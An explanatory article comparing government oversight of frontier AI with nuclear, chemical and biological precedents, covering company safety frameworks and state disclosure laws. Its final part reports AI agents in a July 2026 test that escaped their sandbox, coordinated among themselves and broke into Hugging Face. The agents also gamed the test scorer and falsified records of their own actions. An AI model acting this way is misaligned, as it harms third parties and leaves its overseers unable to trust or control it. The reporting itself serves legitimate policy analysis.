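# Government oversight of frontier AI development compared with nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

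## What state oversight of a dual-use technology consists of

State oversight of a technology is monitoring by a public authority that can use the law to compel information, access or a change of conduct. Governments apply it most heavily to dual-use technologies, whose beneficial uses rest on the same knowledge, materials or tools as seriously harmful ones. Nuclear power, industrial chemistry and microbiology are the long-standing examples. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are a newer one. The alternative is self-governance, where a company or industry sets its own rules, checks its own compliance and can change the rules when it likes, though most arrangements mix the two.

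### Two meanings of dual-use

In export control, dual-use items are those with both civil and military purposes. The EU regulation, as summarised by EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, includes software and technology among them. Biologists and ethicists usually use the term to mean that the same work can do good or harm. Harris, Acton and Lin's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* traces this second sense to a 2004 National Academy of Sciences report on biotechnology and bioterrorism, and notes that a University of Maryland group later widened it to cover accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

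The two senses overlap only partly. In *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 exchange of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, one contributor gives the example of a poxvirus that kills everyone it infects. It has obvious malign uses but makes a poor military weapon because nobody can control it after release. A drug that relieves post-traumatic stress does good even when an army distributes it. For AI, the good-or-harm sense is more useful because many of the worries concern criminals or accidents on the developer's premises rather than armies.

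Neither sense gives a regulator a list of things to forbid, because both describe what an item could do, while the harm depends on who has it and what they do with it. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (*When the world's at stake*, War on the Rocks). Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, gives the example of a technique for spraying a bacterium that kills gypsy moths, which would also spray anthrax because the two bacteria are so similar. Forbidding the technique would mean giving up the pest control. Forge also argues that the category would become unmanageably large if the mere possibility of a bad use were enough, since people can make weapons out of nails and mobile phones.

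Forge's own definition is narrower. An item counts as dual-use if weapons were not its main purpose but there is either a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. This is easier to apply, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" high or great, and Forge accepts that the answer changes with time and place. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the label had failed to identify the research in their field that needs extra scrutiny.

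Labelling a technology dual-use can start a procedure. Under the EU regulation, an exporter of a listed item needs an authorisation. The exporter must tell the national authority who will use the item, in which country and for what, and must then keep records for five years. Officials judge the particular sale. Much of the oversight of dual-use technology works this way, with a broad category determining which cases officials examine individually. To do the same for AI, officials need some idea of what to examine.

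### How developers build a frontier model

A developer starts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths. The developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through the network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths (the model's "weights") until the network's outputs fit the data. The developer then trains the model further, for instance to follow instructions or to refuse harmful requests, in a stage called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer.

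Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One reason is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold that covers only frontier models today will cover many others in a few years.

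Suppose that an imaginary company sets 100,000 chips to work for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the company manages to use 30% of that capacity. The calculation is a multiplication:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

= 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

At two dollars per chip-hour, the run costs about $430 million. For comparison, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days.

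The final training run, which produces the named model, comes at the end of a longer process. The company first runs smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% of the budgets of the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These estimates cover only three companies and measure money rather than computing operations. Still, a regulator who watches only final runs probably misses most of the companies' spending on research computing.

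Once the model exists, the company can use it in-house, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call internal deployment. The company may later release the model, either by selling access while keeping the weights or by publishing the weights, which it cannot then recall.

Ordinary product regulation starts at the point of sale, when there is a fixed version to test and customers, journalists and competitors will notice if something is wrong with it. But when a company deploys an AI system internally, it can alter the system continuously, so an assessment may be out of date within weeks. Outsiders hear about the system only if the company tells them. Kwon and Casper describe staff using "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems with permission to change the company's code or launch new training runs.

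In other fields, oversight begins before a product is sold. Drug companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before they test on people, and Bommasani and colleagues note that biosecurity rules govern research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it. For AI, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, the safeguards around them and who is in charge of them. The objection to early oversight is that it covers research that may come to nothing, as well as the part of the business where a company has the most to keep secret from its rivals.

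### One training run under six forms of oversight

Suppose the imaginary training run starts in March and ends in late May. In June the company's own tests show that the model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Engineers are already using the model to write code, and the company plans to release it in September. The form of oversight determines what the state knows about this and what it can do. The six forms below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

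Under a **published policy** requirement, the developer has to make its own rules public. In AI the usual document is a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish one, according to the digest of the bill on CalMatters. If this is the only form of oversight, officials know only what is public. They can look up which safeguards the company has promised for a model with serious biological capabilities, but they aren't told in March that a run has begun, or in June about the test. The state can act on a breach of the policy only if it finds out, most likely from an employee, so whistleblower protection is very important to this kind of law.

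**Duties to report** require the developer to tell an authority about certain events, or to file at fixed intervals. Legislators have to settle which events count, what the report must contain, who files it and who receives it. In the imaginary case, the outcome depends almost entirely on which events count. Frontier AI laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", and the definition differs from law to law. If it covers only actual harm, the June result falls outside it, because nobody has been hurt. If the company also owes a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, officials may read about the result in July, in the company's wording. They can then ask questions and alert other agencies. A lack of reports is weak evidence that no incidents have occurred, since developers may not comply. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting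 of adverse reactions to vaccines.

A **declaration** is a formal statement of the materials, sites or activities that a company or state has. It covers everything in a category and is made before anything has gone wrong. In February the company would declare its data centres, its chips and a planned run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so officials would know about the run in time to look into it. This partly solves a circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator needs information to know where to look but can get that information only by looking. A declaration could still be false, though some outside checks exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers. A declaration far below such an estimate would stand out, but a hidden run of modest size would not.

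**Inspection** means that officials visit a site and check it themselves. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site and needs no suspicion of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection, which is a treaty mechanism, is a short-notice visit to any site at the request of one member that suspects another. In April, inspectors could count the chips and compare the computing logs with the declaration. In June, they could read the test results themselves instead of a summary and repeat the tests, or rely on a third-party evaluation by a body that is neither the developer nor the state. Inspections can also expose unrelated confidential information. The plant around a fermenter may contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons, and an AI company's servers hold much more than the evidence of one run. Negotiators deal with this through managed access,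 which means agreed limits on what inspectors may see. Inspectors can find a problem, but fixing it requires somebody with the power to act on their findings.

**Licensing before the activity.** Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. The company would have to apply before March and make its case, and officials could refuse, attach conditions or later withdraw the licence. When the company applies to train the model, there is no model to test, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper on standards and reporting duties for such models, warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A licence to train would therefore have to rest on things like the compute estimate, the security of the site and the company's record. A further licence for internal use could draw on the June tests, and another for release could draw on the summer's experience. The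 evidence improves at each step, but by then more of the possible harm may already have happened. Regulators can also revisit a decision after granting a licence. US regulators examine toxicity studies before they register a pesticide, then re-evaluate it as the science changes, and the system includes conditional registrations and emergency exemptions.

**Emergency orders.** An emergency order stops an activity immediately, before the ordinary procedure is complete. In June the authority could order the company to shut off internal use and cancel the September release. The company would lose the use of its model before it could contest the decision. An order gives officials no new information, however. An authority with this power but no reports, declarations or inspections would learn of the June tests through a leak or not at all, and it might just as easily stop a harmless model because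 of a rumour. An order could also come too late. If the company has already published the weights, an order can stop it from distributing more copies but can't remove those already downloaded.

### Five questions for comparing cases

A reactor, a chemical plant and an AI training run have little in common physically, but we can compare how states oversee them by asking five questions.

- What is watched? It may be a material, a site, an activity or only a document. Officials often watch what they can measure as a stand-in for what worries them, and training compute is a stand-in of this kind.
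- Who checks? The company may check itself, or the job may fall to a third-party evaluator, a national agency or an international inspectorate.
- Who sees the findings? A result that goes to one office in confidence has different effects from one that appears in the newspapers.
- Who can order a stop? The people who check frequently cannot, and have to persuade a court, a minister or a meeting of governments.
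- What does a breach cost? The penalty has to be set against the gain. To a company that has just spent $430 million on a run, a fine of one million is a small extra expense, whereas losing the permission to operate is not.

Commercial secrecy affects who sees the findings. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing it once can end that value. In AI, the secrets include the weights, the sources of the training data and the knowledge of which experiments failed. Knowledge of failed experiments may be worth so much because, going by Denain and Wu's figures, most of the money goes on finding out what works, and a competitor who learns the answer can reach the same result for a fraction of the cost. Companies therefore have a real reason to resist disclosure, but they can also give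 that reason when the information is merely embarrassing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest making public what competitors already know, which would do little harm, and giving sensitive commercial information to the government, provided that the government can keep it safe.

Confidential disclosure carries its own risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the companies it regulates instead of the public's. This can happen without bribery, because officials depend on the companies for data and often for technical expertise, meet company staff every week but rarely meet members of the public, and in some cases hope to work in the industry later. Over the years, they can come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. Capture can also produce strict rules, because a large firm may welcome requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford. It is hard to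 prove from outside, since a regulator may side with a company because the company is right, and when the evidence is confidential the public has no good way to tell.

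## AI companies overseeing themselves

AI companies began governing themselves before the law required it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first safety framework in September 2023, two years before California required large developers to have one. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, such frameworks later became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. How well these frameworks work therefore matters even to people who want the state to take over oversight.

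### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's framework is a useful example because it is detailed and public and has been amended many times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents.

The framework starts from four capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons, where a model could replace a type of expert that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world qualify as. The third covers AI systems with enough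 access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research, especially research on AI itself.

The research threshold gives an idea of how hard these are to write. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling compounds here. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient:

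one normal year = 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

two normal years = 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold twice between February and July 2026. In July it decided that a steady or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Next, the company has to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often. Staff now collect test results and other evidence and make a written case about the risk. The company publishes these cases in a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those already covered, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's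 *Risk Report* (2026) for August defends eight claims in its chapter on misaligned systems, for instance that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. A written case is much more informative than a pass or fail result, but it leaves a great deal to judgement.

Crossing a threshold calls for safeguards. For the basic weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include automated filters for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find a way past the filters, and security against theft of the weights. At the research threshold, it plans to log and analyse all critical internal AI development work. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as internal controls that even a chief executive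 could not get around, but it does not promise to adopt these on its own if other companies do not.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the risk report, judge whether it is adequate and decide on development and release. Then they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to guard the company's public mission. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it too. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions in this way, five of them in 2026.

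OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow the same general pattern with somewhat different thresholds. The 2025 versions of both had a separate category for cyberattacks, unlike Anthropic's four thresholds, and Google DeepMind's added one for harmful manipulation. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and the company's leaders decided.

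### How companies have kept their promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in three of the six domains. "Existential safety" covers preparation for the most extreme risks, such as losing control of AI systems.

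| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies that had also been graded the previous winter, four received a lower grade, one a higher grade and three the same grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. However, reviewers rely on public material and an optional survey, so a company that does good work in private will score badly. They also assess companies' practices, not how much harm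 those practices prevent.

Anthropic weakened its own safety commitments on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new version no longer made this commitment unconditionally. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one careful company stopped while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also presented it as a way to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

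Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all the competitors who have or will soon have one can make a strong safety case and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The first condition will rarely hold in a close race. To judge the second, Anthropic would need detailed knowledge of its rivals' safeguards, which they have little reason to share. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

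On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The evaluator METR had already judged it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Meeting the research threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. On 30 November, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back. The company can resume releases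 whenever it likes, and a pause in general release does not by itself stop internal deployment.

### The November statement on Anthropic

Between the filing and the pause, critics of very different kinds had jointly published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using its safety reputation to court investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

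According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, but the Center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it as having joined the coalition. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. His institute's reviewers had ranked Anthropic first, but with a grade of only C+, so the two judgements are compatible.

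The coalition's breadth makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it also limits what readers can infer from the statement. People who want AI development to stop and people who want it to speed up can agree that a company is untrustworthy without agreeing on a remedy. The accusations about lobbying also differ. The statement's signatories object to "self-serving regulation", while the Center for AI Safety, according to Constantin, accuses Anthropic of having lobbied to weaken safety bills.

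Later that month, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's general strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though not in reply to the statement. He argues that a responsible company at the frontier can lead its rivals to improve. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits to many mistakes and accepts that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

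### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government's response to a run of incidents in which AI models reached into outside computer systems was to ask the companies for another promise. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and a group of executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to adopt for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

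1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

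Six companies signed: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Martinez (2026) notes in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* that the document has seven signatures because Trump also signed it. No Chinese or European developer took part.

The design resembles the way large companies control their finances, with managers, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee. Financial auditors, however, work under laws that punish false accounts. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalty or enforcer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while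 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Robles (2026) reported the same day, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

### Self-governance and the five questions

Self-governance is strongest in its choice of what to monitor. Anthropic's thresholds are based on dangerous capabilities, while a law based on training compute has to use compute as a proxy for them. A developer can monitor capabilities directly because it has the model, the logs and the staff who built it.

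Anthropic chooses its own outside reviewer, but it needs the Trust's approval and excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. It must commission a full outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, though the company may keep that review private. The accord also provides for outside auditors, but neither arrangement gives government officials the right to enter a company's premises.

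Anthropic gives the complete risk report to its board, the Trust and at least 200 employees. It gives the public a version with some passages removed, usually with a brief reason for each removal. Under the accord, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. A state authority could demand the full report, though it might also keep the contents from the public.

Under either arrangement, nobody outside the company can order it to stop. A company that breaks its promise damages its reputation and may lose staff, customers or investors who cared about the promise. That harm may be considerable for a company that has just sold shares to the public, but it depends on outsiders learning of the breach and caring about it. No official is required to prove the breach or to set a penalty in proportion to what the company gained.

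### The arguments for and against

Advocates of self-governance argue first that developers have the expertise. The people who build a model usually know best how it might fail, and Anthropic's changing tests suggest that a fixed government exam would soon be outdated. Expertise is a good reason to have developers run tests, but a weaker one for letting them judge the results, because an agency can hire specialists or place evaluators inside a company. Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes in its own policy that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei calls in his essay for legislation on risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

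Companies can also correct a rule faster than a legislature can. When readers found an ambiguity in the February 2026 definition of the research threshold, Anthropic had a clearer one in force by 2 April. Critics can answer that the company used the same procedure to remove its promise to pause. Legislators can also avoid some of the delay by setting the duty in statute and letting an agency update the tests.

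Self-oversight also makes it easier for companies to learn from mistakes, because they face less legal risk in discussing them. In 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its first policy. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A company facing fines might have kept quiet about both. However, Anthropic responded to missing a three-month deadline by extending it to six months. It said that the shorter interval led to rushed and worse tests, which is plausible, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could give the same explanation.

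Competition is the most serious problem for self-governance, and Anthropic's own explanation of the February change is the best evidence of this. A company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Amodei replies that competition for staff and customers can reward caution, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead. The November pause fits that account, but it is one company's decision. A rule binding every developer would remove the disadvantage of slowing down first. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology because others will do so anyway has an even greater duty to change those circumstances.

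The companies also assess their own work. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to do this, ran the comparison and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The result may well be right, but Anthropic chose the goal, decided how to measure it and judged whether it had been met. Its defenders can point out that it declared the research threshold met in November, even though doing so just before a share sale was inconvenient, and that METR was free to publish its disagreement with the company's earlier assessment.

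Finally, a company can take back its promises, and it should be able to drop a safety measure that turns out not to work. Anthropic makes such changes openly, with a board vote and a public log, but it doesn't have to publish a weaker policy until the day it takes effect. A legislature that repeals a law has to do so in public, by a vote of people whom the affected voters can remove.

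## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California turned part of this voluntary system into law in September 2025. SB 53, written by state senator Scott Wiener, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to give the companies' existing commitments legal force and hold them all to the same terms. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act. These laws rely mainly on disclosure. A developer still decides how to manage the risks of its models, but must tell the public or an authority what it has decided and, in some cases, what has gone wrong.

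### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who starts a training run of that size is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

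The imaginary run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP is more than twice the threshold. At the same price per chip-hour, a run of exactly 10^26 would cost about $190 million, which few companies can afford. The revenue test is meant to spare smaller firms behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor guide to who is at the frontier. A start-up could raise $430 million from investors, train the imaginary model and escape the heavier duties because it had almost no sales. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

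### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The Act doesn't set a minimum for any of them, so a company with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that it contained no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain their practices.

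Once a company publishes its framework, though, SB 53 requires the company to follow it, which is the main difference from self-governance. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Act does not forbid such a change.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they may redact trade secrets. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments of models they use internally, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule"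 that they choose.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

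Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. There are four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
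- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The last kind is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

The Office reviews these reports and may pass them to other parts of the state government or to federal officials, but the public has no right to see them. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymized annual summary. Under the Act, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. The Act protects certain employees who report dangers, but it doesn't let officials enter a company's premises, test a model or hold back a release.

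So in the imaginary case, officials hear nothing in March. The June result on biological weapons isn't a critical safety incident, because it involved neither injury nor deception. If the company assesses the risk of letting its engineers use the model, a summary might reach the Office around September, about when the company releases the model to the public.

### What California gave up, and what New York and Illinois added

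Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required considerably more of developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power and required developers to have safety programmes in place before training began. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that companies would also have had to determine whether their products could lead to mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual third-party audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, as did eight Californian members of Congress, who called the dangers hypothetical. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security".

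Newsom then convened the experts whose report on frontier AI policy led to SB 53. Legislators also weakened that bill before passing it. An earlier version required annual third-party audits from 2030, a delay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final Act requires companies only to describe how they use third parties. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the final votes, amendments in September 2025 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some types of incident to cases of actual harm.

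By October 2026, three states had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York still has a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, and a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, $3 million. It also puts an office to oversee developers in the state's Department of Financial Services.

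Illinois' SB 315 requires third-party audits, which California considered and dropped. An auditor with access to internal records could find broken commitments that outsiders would miss. The audits' value depends on what the auditor checks. Checking that a company followed its own framework is useful, but a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

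The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, about six months after the law took effect, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had deliberately turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, relying instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment with almost no connection to the outside. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

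METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. The attackers were AI agents, systems that pursue a task with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had a test task that was impossible as set, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and accounts of their motive differ. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that they wanted the answers to the test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets.

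The investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on the premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the terms excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. These circumstances are a good reason to treat the report as strong evidence of what the agents did, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI's management had been careless.

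### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The incident plainly falls outside most of the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was killed or injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. It falls less clearly outside the clause on deception. METR found that the agents did extensive research into how to falsify or delete records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. KQED reported that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only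 tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

The state could reasonably reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, or that small falsifications did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. But Snow testified 16 days before METR published its evidence, and a developer in the same position would have had to judge the question alone. The company is the first to decide whether an event fits the definition, and if it decides that the event doesn't, officials may never learn that the question arose.

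Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own soon after OpenAI's. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, or one in May in which OpenAI agents took over a German website.

### What OpenAI and Wiener proposed

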